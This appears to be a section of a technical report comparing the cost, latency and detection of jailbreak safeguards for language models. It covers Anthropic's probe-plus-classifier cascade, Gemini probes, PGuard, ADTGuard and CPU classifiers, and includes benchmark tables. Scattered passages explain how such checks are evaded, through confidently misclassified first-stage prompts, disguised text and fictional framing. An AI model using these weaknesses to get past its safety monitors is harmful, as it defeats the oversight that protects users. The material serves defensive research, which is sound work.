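The next version used two exchange classifiers. A small internal model checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about three times as large and needed about three times the compute. Only the second classifier could refuse. The researchers set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't inconvenience the user.

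If the Haiku classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433.

The small model accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, which matches the share the researchers report. The 0.433 total means the cascade uses about 2.3 times less compute than running the Haiku classifier on everything.

The total saving over the earlier exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, because the researchers also moved to newer models and improved the serving pipeline. They report that the updated Haiku classifier alone cut compute by a factor of 3. That would leave a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, which doesn't match the 2.3 calculated from its parts.

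The production system offers a way to check, because it runs the same kind of Haiku classifier on about 5.5% of traffic. If the cascade saved a factor of 2.3, the Haiku classifier would have a relative compute of 64 when run on all traffic, and 5.5% of that is 3.5, the figure in the table. If the newer model and pipeline saved a factor of 3, the classifier's relative compute would be 50 and the production system's would be 2.75. The newer model and pipeline therefore probably saved a factor of about 2.3, and so did the cascade. The difference between 3.5 and 2.75 could also come from the traffic, for example if suspicious exchanges are longer than average.

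The small model used 77% of the compute, so escalating fewer exchanges could save only a little more. Reducing the escalation rate from 10% to 5.5%, for example, would have cut the total by only a tenth. To save much more, the researchers needed a first stage that used much less compute.

The cascade was about as secure as the single exchange classifier in the reward programme, where no attack got answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

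### A linear probe on the protected model

To replace the small model, the researchers trained a linear probe. At each token, Claude computes a list of numbers in every layer, and the probe joins these lists into one long vector ψ. It then calculates

z = W·ψ + b and p = σ(z),

which is the formula in StreamGuard's classification head, except that StreamGuard's vector comes from a separate guard model. The value z is called a logit. Zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, and higher values mean that the exchange is more likely to be harmful.

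The formula is simple, but training the probe to score unfinished answers is harder. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that paragraph, since it leads to harm half the time. The probe would then raise false alarms on harmless openings.

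The researchers made two changes. They first averaged the logits over the most recent 16 tokens,

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16,

so that one unusual token couldn't raise the score very far by itself. They then gave each position a weight in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The sum runs over all scored positions s in the exchange, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The total loss is the sum of wₜ times the ordinary prediction error at each position.

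With smoothed logits of −4, 0 and 4 at three positions, the weights are about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, almost the entire penalty falls on the position that came closest to a false alarm. This suits a streaming system, where a single flag can cut off the answer.

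On live text, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token window. Each new average combines the old average with the newest logit, so the server stores only one number per conversation. Smoothing should make the probe react a little later than it would to a single token's score, but the researchers don't quantify the delay.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data contained no exchanges from these people. Each classifier's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe, which read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, stopped more attacks than the cascade's small model and nearly as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer, and more succeeded when it used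 fewer.

Both training changes helped, and they worked best together. The weighted loss also beat the 2025 method, which gradually shifted training towards the highest score in the answer. Attacks succeeded least often with a window of about 16 tokens. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, even after harmful text had appeared, so the real attack success rates may be higher than reported.

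The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the other classifiers did. If it could refuse requests by itself, chemists and biologists would probably have more of their harmless questions refused. As the first stage of a cascade, it only sends flagged questions to a second classifier, and the extra check uses more of the operator's compute.

### 377 thousand operations against 8 billion

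To show how cheap the probe is, the researchers take Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as an example. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives the probe 188,416 learned weights. At two operations per weight, it needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe's 377,000. The protected model would need about 54 billion, so the probe would add less than 0.001%. The comparison with the classifier doesn't depend much on the assumed dimensions, because a model with twice as many activations would raise the probe's operations to about 754,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the classifier's.

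These figures count only arithmetic, and *PGuard*'s timings showed that integrating a probe into the serving software can add much more time than the probe's arithmetic does. The researchers' claim that the probe adds effectively no overhead is therefore well supported for arithmetic but not for time. They compared the four systems on compute, security and refusals, but not on latency.

When training the probe, the researchers found that moving stored activations between GPU memory and other storage took far longer than recomputing them with the protected model. They therefore recomputed the activations and used each set to train several versions of the probe at once.

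### Averaging the probe with a classifier

A probe and a separate language model tend to make different mistakes. On the attack data, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than the small model's scores did, although all three had learned from the same kind of training data. The researchers tried averaging the logits of each pair:

z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the small model combined with Haiku, even though that pair requires running a second language model. The researchers chose the weighting α for each pair using the same attacks they then reported results on, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. For the probe and Haiku, however, equal weighting worked almost as well as the best α, so this probably made little difference to their result.

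Anthropic then ran Haiku only when the probe's score passed a threshold, and averaged its logit with the probe's in those cases. On the red-teaming data, this stopped more attacks than running Haiku alone on all traffic and used a hundredth of the compute. Haiku accounted for nearly all of the remaining compute, which implies that it ran on only about 1% of exchanges.

The reduction was smaller in production, where the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so Haiku used about an eighteenth of the compute it would have used to check everything. The hundredfold reduction was measured at one threshold on a collection of attacks, so the eighteenfold reduction is a better guide for a service with ordinary users.

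### The production version

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model generates the answer. Once the score passes the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system calculates

z = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm. If the classifier gives it a logit of −4, the combined logit is −0.7, or 33%. If the classifier gives it only −2, the combined logit is 0.2, or 55%. The classifier's logit can therefore outweigh the probe's if it is negative enough.

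Anthropic ran this system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real requests without affecting what users received. It would have refused 0.05% of all queries and less than 1% of the escalated exchanges.

Removing the small language model accounts for most of the drop in compute from 27.8 to 3.5. If the probe had escalated 10% of traffic, as the small model did, the system would still have used less than a quarter of the cascade's compute. Lowering the escalation rate to 5.5% reduces that share to about an eighth.

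The design probably moves some of the delay to the escalated exchanges. The Haiku classifier starts running partway through an answer with no cache, so it must first process the prompt and everything written so far. In the earlier estimate for an 8B guard on an H100, processing 20,000 tokens took just over a second. If Anthropic's classifier takes about as long and the system holds back text while it runs, the escalated 5.5% of exchanges would pause for about a second and the rest would not pause.

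Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the announcement accompanying the paper, describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's. That figure compares the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals from 2025, which came from a small sample and wasn't statistically significant. The older design refused 0.073% of queries in the later comparison, and against that rate the drop is about 32%. The production system refused 14 more queries per 100,000 than the two-stage cascade (0.036%), a difference that could come from the protected model, the time of year or the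 classifiers. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower in each case.

### About 1% of what?

The paper's headline result is that the production system has 40 times less compute overhead than the exchange classifier, which had the highest overhead of the four. Compared with the older design that used separate classifiers, the reduction is a factor of 29.

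The paper gives only relative compute. The figure of roughly 1% on top of the protected model's own compute comes from Anthropic's announcement and applies to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic ran the month of live testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet models generally use less compute than Opus models, so the same Haiku classifier would probably add a larger percentage to Sonnet 4.5's compute.

If the older design added 23.7%, a system with 3.5% of its compute would add about 0.8%, which is close to 1%. This calculation is approximate because the 2025 price estimate and the later compute measurements describe somewhat different systems. The estimate assumed two Haiku classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the later paper's comparison used a smaller output classifier and a newer Sonnet.

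The overhead can also be estimated separately from list prices. At DigitalOcean's prices for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and with average Claude.ai lengths from 2025, running a Haiku classifier on every exchange would add about 18% to the cost, and running it on 5.5% of exchanges would add about 1%. The percentage would be lower for Opus 4.0, which had a higher list price. An overhead of around 1% is therefore plausible for a large protected model, but this estimate is too rough to distinguish 0.5% from 1.5%.

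Anthropic has published few other figures for classifier overhead. Its report on the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the classifiers' compute overhead as moderate but gives no percentage. Those classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, and vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of them.

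In the same month as the 1% announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers make up close to 5% of total inference costs for some models, an overhead of about 5.3% on the remaining costs. He did not name the models or the version of the classifiers. Opus 4.0's list price was five times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 2025 classifiers would have added about 4.7% to its inference cost. The two-stage cascade, at 27.8% of the older design's compute, would have added about 6.6% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Either could explain Amodei's figure, so it need not contradict the 1% for the newest system.

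Anthropic later used the same arrangement for the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5, according to NeuralTrust, a security company. A probe checks all traffic, and flagged conversations go to a language-model classifier. Adding a probe for a second domain takes little compute, but it can also send more exchanges to the language-model classifiers. If the weapons and cyber probes each escalated 5.5% of exchanges, with no overlap, those classifiers would have to check 11%.

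Amodei considers the classifiers worth the cost, but notes that they reduce Anthropic's profit margins and that no rule requires companies to keep them. He worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. Removing classifiers with a 23.7% overhead would cut a company's inference bill by about 19%, compared with about 1% for classifiers with a 1% overhead.

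## How much can be saved by reading the protected model's own activations?

On a full GPU, running a separate large guard model can add as much as 170% to the cost of serving the protected model. A detector that reads the protected model's activations added only 2% to 4% in the same tests, with similar average detection scores. Anthropic reports that its production system adds roughly 1%, including a language model that checks suspicious exchanges. The developer needs access to the protected model's internals and has to train a new detector for each model. Small detectors also miss some disguised attacks that a language model would catch.

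### One retrained layer in place of a second model

Before Anthropic built its production probe, its researchers tested detectors that reuse the protected model's own computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four such detectors with separate classifiers of several sizes, which added from 0.6% (the smallest) to about 25% (the largest) to the protected model's compute. Every classifier read only the prompt and was meant to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons.

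Three of the detectors were linear probes that handled long prompts differently:

- The plain-average probe averages the activations over all tokens and computes one score.
- The moving-average probe scores every token, smooths the scores with eₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·eₜ₋₁, and takes the highest smoothed value.
- The suffix probe adds a paragraph asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then scores only the last token.

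The fourth detector was a retrained copy of the protected model's final layer. It shared all the earlier layers with that model and used the same added paragraph as the suffix probe did.

| Detector | Assumed compute overhead | Overhead of a separate classifier that detects about as well |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 25% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between 2% and 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between 2% and 9% |
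| Plain-average probe | 0.1% | below 0.6% |

The overheads in the middle column are illustrative because the true values depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential. The ranking is still plausible, since one layer of a large model needs far less compute than a second model a quarter of its size. Retraining 2 to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

The added paragraph probably accounts for most of the retrained layer's 4.25%. It is about 130 tokens long, and the whole protected model has to process each token. That adds almost 9% to a 1,500-token prompt but less than 1% to the 19,323-token average in Anthropic's traffic sample. The paragraph can also delay the first token of the answer, while a small separate classifier running in parallel can avoid that delay.

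Cunningham and colleagues also used the detectors as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-size classifier as the second. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer each cut the compute needed for checking more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. The test set included about 2,500 prompts from human attackers, but the attackers were targeting other classifiers on other models. The results therefore don't show how well a probe would resist a direct attack.

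### A short attack in a very long prompt

The plain-average probe does badly on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the evidence of an attack. An attack that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.01% of the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes they trained to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Google has since used their findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

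The researchers created very long test prompts by surrounding requests with code from software repositories. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as stories. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The overall error covers nine test sets and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Story attacks missed | Overall error |
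|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Taking the highest moving average finds attacks in long prompts, but a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has as many chances to produce a high score by accident. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but one trained on short prompts still missed most attacks in long ones. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

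The rolling attention probe avoids that cost. It trains only on short prompts, and at each token it computes a weighted average over the latest 10 tokens,

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼ·vⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its learned weight. The highest of these averages is the probe's final score. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute an attack, and a single unusual token usually can't set off an alarm by itself.

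The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a Gemini classifier. In the detailed results, the rolling attention probe beats only the smallest language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had an overall error of 3.71%. Flash and Pro did better than the probe, with errors of 2.04% and 2.21%, although the paper's summary presents the probes as better than language models. The probe also missed twice as many of the story attacks as Flash did.

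Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by combining the probe with Flash. They used the probe's score when it was very high or very low, and passed the remaining 8% or so of cases to Flash. This kind of cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

### Why a tiny detector can slow a whole server

Compute ratios like these don't measure how long a probe takes on a real server. The server's CPU tells the GPU when to start each kernel, a small program that performs an operation such as a matrix multiplication. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds however little it computes, so a probe made of many tiny operations can spend more time starting kernels than running them.

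*PGuard*, which classifies risks in nine groups, originally needed 18 small matrix multiplications for each set of scores. Its developers at Alibaba combined the weights into larger matrices, which reduced the number to two.

Synchronisation can cause a longer delay. The CPU normally queues the model's next operations while the GPU is still working on the current ones. If the CPU has to read a risk score first, it waits for the GPU to finish, and the GPU then waits for new instructions, which delays every request in the batch. The Alibaba team kept most of the detector's bookkeeping on the GPU and copied the scores in the background.

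Detectors that remember earlier tokens have another problem. During prefill, the protected model processes thousands of tokens in parallel, but a simple running average needs the result for one token before it can start on the next. If m is the average, h is the activation vector and α sets how fast old evidence fades, the average at token t can also be calculated from any earlier token s:

mₜ = (1 − α)^(t−s)·mₛ + Σ α(1 − α)^(t−j)·hⱼ, with j running from s + 1 to t.

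This formula needs only one earlier average and the activations since then, so the GPU can calculate the averages for a whole chunk of the prompt with one matrix multiplication.

Scoring every token also wastes work if the system uses only some of the scores. The serving software in these tests, SGLang, records the kernels for a decode step and replays the recording for each new token. The first version included the scoring step in that recording, so the GPU scored every token. The developers then split the recording in two, which lets the server update the detector's memory at every token but score only some of them. Scoring every tenth token removes 90% of the scoring work but can delay a flag by up to nine tokens.

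### One to three per cent on real serving software

*PGuard* reads three of the protected model's layers and learns how much weight to give each one at every token. It comes in three versions. The stateless version judges each token from its current activations alone, although these already reflect the earlier text. The EMA-attention version also keeps several moving averages that fade at different rates. In the GRU version, a small recurrent network updates one compact vector at every token of the answer.

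The developers tested the three versions on Qwen models with 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters, running on one, two and four GPUs. Each test ran eight requests at once, with prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 tokens. They alternated runs with and without the detector on the same machine. The first two columns show the worst result across all models and prompt lengths.

| Version | Largest increase in TTFT | Largest increase in TPOT | Throughput loss on the 122B model |
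|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 1.54% | 1.78% | 0.82–1.18% |
| EMA-attention | 3.56% | 2.40% | 2.11–2.26% |
| GRU | 1.38% | 3.07% | 1.41–1.65% |

If an answer normally starts after 1 second and continues at 50 milliseconds per token, a 3.56% increase in time to first token (TTFT) would delay the start by 36 milliseconds. A 3.07% increase in time per output token (TPOT) would add about 0.8 seconds over 500 tokens.

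The next table shows how much throughput each version cost before and after the optimisations.

| Version | 9B model | 35B model | 122B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 2.42% → 1.21% | 3.67% → 0.16% | 2.42% → 0.76% |
| EMA-attention | 4.62% → 1.99% | 5.28% → 1.98% | 4.55% → 1.53% |
| GRU | 3.30% → 0.90% | 4.87% → 1.09% | 3.48% → 0.92% |

For the GRU version, copying scores in the background helped most, saving 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points, and skipping unused scores saved another 0.3 to 0.7 points. The same skipping change saved 0.9 to 2.2 points for the EMA-attention version and 0.4 to 2.4 for the stateless version. Combining the classifiers' matrices saved the stateless version a further 1.0 to 1.4 points.

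The effect of each optimisation is hard to measure precisely. On the 35B model, one optimisation appeared to cut EMA-attention's loss from 4.33% to 0.79%, and the next two appeared to raise it to 3.63%. The optimised GRU version lost 1.09% in one series of tests on that model and 2.02% in another with the same load and text lengths. The overall reduction is convincing despite this noise.

The GRU version added 3.6% overhead when the developers ran the GPU at full load. Earlier detectors that read activations added 4% to 18% and scored lower on detection. Replacing a separate guard saves much less when the protected model is large. An 8B guard with a cache adds only about 8% to the compute of a 100B model, so replacing it with a detector that adds 2% would save about 6 percentage points.

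### Twelve per cent on a simpler setup

*ADTGuard* has a higher measured overhead. It attaches a detector with about 15.6 million parameters to an 8B model. At each token, the detector selects four of the model's layers to read and updates a running state. With a 1,000-token prompt, generating a 1,024-token answer took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, an increase of 12.36%. The detector added about 2.33 milliseconds per token, and this barely changed with prompt length.

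Very little of that time can come from reading the detector's parameters. At four bytes each, they occupy about 62 MB, which the NVIDIA A800 GPU in the test can read in about 0.03 milliseconds. Small kernels and waiting probably account for most of the rest. The researchers used Transformers, a general-purpose library, and did not use recorded kernel sequences or overlap the model's work with the detector's. The CPU also read the risk decision after every token.

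This setup slowed the protected model too. An A800 can read an 8B model's parameters in about 8 milliseconds, but each token took almost 19 milliseconds even without the detector. Better serving software would speed up both the model and the detector, so the percentage overhead could rise or fall.

*ADTGuard*'s 12% can't be compared directly with the 1% to 3% that the Alibaba team measured. The Alibaba server handled eight requests at once, so one kernel could process tokens for several users, while *ADTGuard* handled one request at a time. The Alibaba team also scored only some tokens and sent the scores alongside the text without holding it back. The GPUs and protected models also differed. A fair ranking would require running both detectors on the same server, with the same model and the same rule for releasing text.

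A model computes a token's activations when it processes that token as input, which happens in the step that generates the next token. *ADTGuard* is designed to release a token only after checking its activations, so the first token has to wait for an extra decode step. Its TTFT rose from 103.5 to 127.2 milliseconds. Most of the increase came from the decode step, which took about 19 milliseconds, and the detector, which took about 2. With a 128-token prompt, TTFT nearly doubled, from 24.7 to 46.3 milliseconds, though few users would notice the difference.

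The detector's F1 on streamed answers was 0.6 to 5.1 points higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B's on four test sets and 4.4 points lower on a fifth. The researchers trained both on data from each test set, so both might do worse on unfamiliar traffic.

How the detector was trained had a large effect on false positives. At first, every token of a harmful answer was labeled harmful, including a harmless opening. The researchers gradually replaced those labels with the detector's own estimates of where the risk began. On one test set, changing the labels reduced the number of harmless answers the detector interrupted from 137 to 38 of 467, but increased the number of harmful answers it missed from 10 to 31 of 533. Even the lower false-positive rate, about 8%, is too high for a detector that blocks answers by itself.

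### Detection compared with separate guards

The results for *PGuard* cover more test sets. The table gives average F1 on prompts and answers, and then the share of text flagged in two kinds of traffic that should be mostly harmless. The borderline prompts come from OR-Bench and a similar test set, XSTest. The first three rows are the versions for the 9B model.

| Guard | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Borderline prompts flagged | WildChat prompts flagged | WildChat answers flagged |
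|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 82.2 | 79.5 | 16.1% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| EMA-attention | 83.6 | 83.3 | 13.6% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| GRU | 83.6 | 86.0 | 13.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 81.4 | 86.6 | 10.3% | 13.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 83.4 | 83.0 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.3 | 88.1 | 4.0% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 81.0 | 81.6 | 4.9% | 5.5% | 1.4% |

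On prompts, the built-in detector matches the best separate guards. On answers, the GRU version comes close to Qwen3Guard-Gen and scores three points above Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it flags more than twice as many WildChat answers as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. All the separate guards flag fewer borderline prompts than the built-in detector. Some WildChat conversations are harmful, so not every flag is an error. But a detector that flags 5% of answers would need a higher threshold or a second stage before it could block anything in a public chatbot.

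Keeping information from earlier tokens helps mainly with answers, where the GRU version scores 6.5 points higher than the stateless one. It also makes the scores steadier. In one test, about 93% of flagged answers had at least 50 consecutive high-risk tokens with EMA-attention, compared with 60% to 69% with the stateless version. However, the stateless version did best on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with an average F1 of 83.3. EMA-attention averaged 77.3 and scored only 24.5 on one set of biology questions. An operator that cares mainly about these risks could therefore use the stateless version, which needs the least compute.

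When the versions with memory detected an unsafe answer, they usually did so early. They flagged 86.3% of these answers within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth.

### What the first stage misses, the second never checks

If the first stage of a cascade passes on a share R₁ of harmful items and the second flags a share R₂ of those, the cascade catches

R = R₁ · R₂,

which can never be more than R₁. The rolling attention probe for Gemini missed 42.5% of the story attacks at its chosen threshold. If it passed on only what it flagged at that threshold, even a perfect second stage would catch no more than 57.5%. The first stage of a cascade therefore needs a lower threshold than a probe that works alone, which raises the escalation rate.

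In the jailbreak stress test of the *PGuard* cascade, the first stage did not reduce detection. The published percentages fit a test with 62 harmful items, of which the cascade caught 59. YuFeng-XGuard, the cascade's second-stage guard, also caught 59 on its own, apparently the same ones. With so few items, one or two different ones could change the result.

On the harmless Alpaca instructions, YuFeng-XGuard alone would have blocked 0.144% of responses and the detector alone 0.215%. The cascade blocked fewer, 0.056%, because it blocks a response only when both flag it.

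Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the same rule by making the weak first stage confident that a prompt is harmless, so that the stronger stage never checks it. Their cascade sometimes scored slightly higher than its second stage alone, because the two classifiers made different mistakes. That advantage could disappear if an attacker searched for prompts that the first stage misses.

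None of these tests establishes how often such a search would succeed. *PGuard* uses fixed collections of jailbreaks, and its developers suggest that role-play and fictional framing may hide the signals it relies on. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### A new detector for every model

An operator who uses a model through a company's API normally cannot read its activations, so they have to run a separate guard or rely on the provider's safeguards. Even an operator with full access needs a detector that works with their serving software. The Alibaba team has integrated its detector with SGLang and is still working on a version for vLLM, another widely used system.

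Activations also differ between models, so a detector trained on one model does not carry over to another. For each new model, even one from the same family, the Alibaba team has to find the most useful layers and then train a detector. Its text training set has about 229,000 examples. Each detector also needs its own thresholds for 29 risk categories, with separate settings for prompts and answers. An operator can place a separate guard in front of a new model without retraining the guard, so a service that changes models every few months could lose part of the saving to retraining detectors.

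The detector's parameters use at most 0.41 GiB per GPU, far less than the 16 GB of an 8B guard. During processing, the stateless version needs up to 0.19 GiB of working memory, the GRU version up to 0.69 GiB and the EMA-attention version up to 2.69 GiB. To make room, the developers reserved 80% of GPU memory for the model and its key-value cache in the GRU and EMA-attention tests, compared with 90% in the stateless tests.

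The runs without a detector had the same limit. This isolates the detector's effect on speed but leaves out the effect of the smaller cache. On an 80 GB GPU, 10% of memory is 8 GB, enough to hold about 30 conversations of 2,000 tokens for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. Losing that space would make little difference with eight requests running at once, but on a busy server it could mean smaller batches and a larger loss of throughput than the tests measured.

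## How far can small classifiers and cascades reduce the cost?

A small classifier can check a million prompts for a few dollars or less, and on attacks that resemble its training data it can match a language model with 2 billion parameters. It does much worse on unfamiliar attacks, so it is more useful as the first stage of a cascade than as the only check. A cascade saves money as long as few requests reach the expensive stage, but it doesn't always save time. Unlike activation probes, small classifiers need only the text, so they work even when the operator rents the protected model through an API.

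### From word counts to small encoders

The simplest classifiers use word statistics. They turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase in a fixed vocabulary, usually with a weighting called TF-IDF:

weight = (times the word appears in the prompt) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in nearly every prompt gets a weight close to zero, while a rare one gets a high weight. A support vector machine (SVM) then multiplies each weight by a learned number and adds up the results. LightGBM instead combines the answers of many small decision trees. Both run on an ordinary processor (CPU).

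An embedding classifier runs the prompt through a small neural network, which produces an embedding, a few hundred numbers that represent the prompt's meaning. A logistic regression or a set of decision trees then classifies the embedding. The logistic regression uses the same formula as a linear probe, but its inputs come from a separate small model. Two differently worded requests can have similar embeddings, so the classifier depends less on exact vocabulary.

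A small encoder is a neural network that processes the whole text in one pass and outputs a score directly. For example, Meta trained the Prompt Guard 2 network itself to recognise attacks, instead of adding a classifier to a general-purpose embedding.

### Familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared five CPU classifiers with three neural networks on 43,523 prompts from nine public collections. To test them on familiar data, they mixed all nine collections and held out 15% of the prompts. To test them on unfamiliar data, they trained on four collections and tested on 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from the other five.

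| Classifier | Hardware | Time per prompt | Cost per million | F1, familiar | Attacks caught, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 96.4 | 27.0% |
| LightGBM | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 96.8 | 26.0% |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 96.0 | 97.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | 96.3 | 47.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 97.4 | 66.5% |

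The SVM came within one point of Gemma on familiar attacks, at about an eightieth of the cost. LightGBM wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless prompts in this test. That is too many for a chatbot that blocks prompts based on this check alone, but acceptable for the first stage of a cascade.

These costs are rough because the researchers timed the CPU classifiers on a 32-core server and the neural networks on an A100 GPU, then multiplied those times by the hourly prices of smaller cloud machines. They also assumed that the hardware handles one request at a time, without batching, which makes the GPU look expensive. Using the earlier estimate for Uber's accelerator of $3 an hour and 50 checks per second, a guard with 30 billion parameters costs about $17 per million checks, not much more than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma in the table. Batching would therefore narrow the price gap between the neural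 networks and the SVM, but the SVM would still be far cheaper.

The CPU classifiers did badly on unfamiliar attacks because a word outside the training vocabulary adds nothing to the score. An attack written in new words therefore gets a clearly safe score. LightGBM gave 72% of the unfamiliar attacks such a score.

Mamba-130M, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running state, appears to be much better at detection, but it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the unfamiliar test, compared with about 3 for LightGBM. Its detection rate may also be inflated. Gemma's F1 on that test rose from 79.5 to 99.7 when the researchers trained it on the mixture of all nine collections, which probably contained most of the test prompts. They used a single trained version of Mamba for every test, so it may also have seen many of those prompts in training.

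In a third test, the researchers disguised the prompts with misspellings, invisible characters and digits in place of letters. LightGBM scored 94.8 and Gemma 68.7, which the researchers present as a strength of CPU classifiers. But an appendix gives LightGBM only 34.6 on disguised prompts. The most likely explanation is that the higher score comes from a version trained on disguised text, which would make the comparison with Gemma unfair.

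A small neural network can still be slow on a CPU. Mamba-130M took 1.7 seconds per prompt without a GPU, 70 times as long as with one, because the software fell back to a slow step-by-step method.

### A cascade that saves money but not time

Majhi and colleagues combined these classifiers in a cascade called GuardChain. A list of text patterns catches obvious attacks, LightGBM scores the rest from 0 to 1, and Mamba-130M checks only prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65. On familiar prompts, the patterns decided about 18% of cases and LightGBM 80%, which left 1.9% for Mamba-130M on the GPU.

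At the listed prices, the cascade costs about $2.40 per million prompts, compared with $6.80 for running Mamba on everything. But it took 32.8 milliseconds per prompt on average, compared with 24.3 for Mamba alone, because LightGBM, its first stage, is slower than Mamba. The SVM would have been a better first stage for latency.

The cascade was also less accurate than either of its classifiers alone, with an F1 of 91.1. Most of the loss came from the pattern list, the stage that needed the least computation. Adding the list to LightGBM lowered the F1 from 96.8 to 90.9, which corresponds to roughly 400 more errors among 5,924 prompts.

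On unfamiliar attacks, the cascade sent 20.3% of prompts to Mamba but still caught only 40% of the attacks. LightGBM had classified most of the missed attacks as safe with too much confidence for the escalation rule to apply. Widening the range of scores that counts as uncertain recovers some of them but escalates more prompts. On disguised prompts, with an SVM as the first stage, the widest range tested raised the F1 from 49 to 82 and the escalation rate from 6% to 55%.

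The researchers also trained a small model to decide which prompts to escalate. On ordinary prompts, it escalated 1.1% and had a higher F1 than the fixed rule. On disguised prompts, it escalated 0.4% and its F1 was 31, compared with 39 for the fixed rule. The model had learned from ordinary prompts when the first stage was reliable, and what it learned did not hold for disguised ones.

### Prompt Guard 2 and compressed guards

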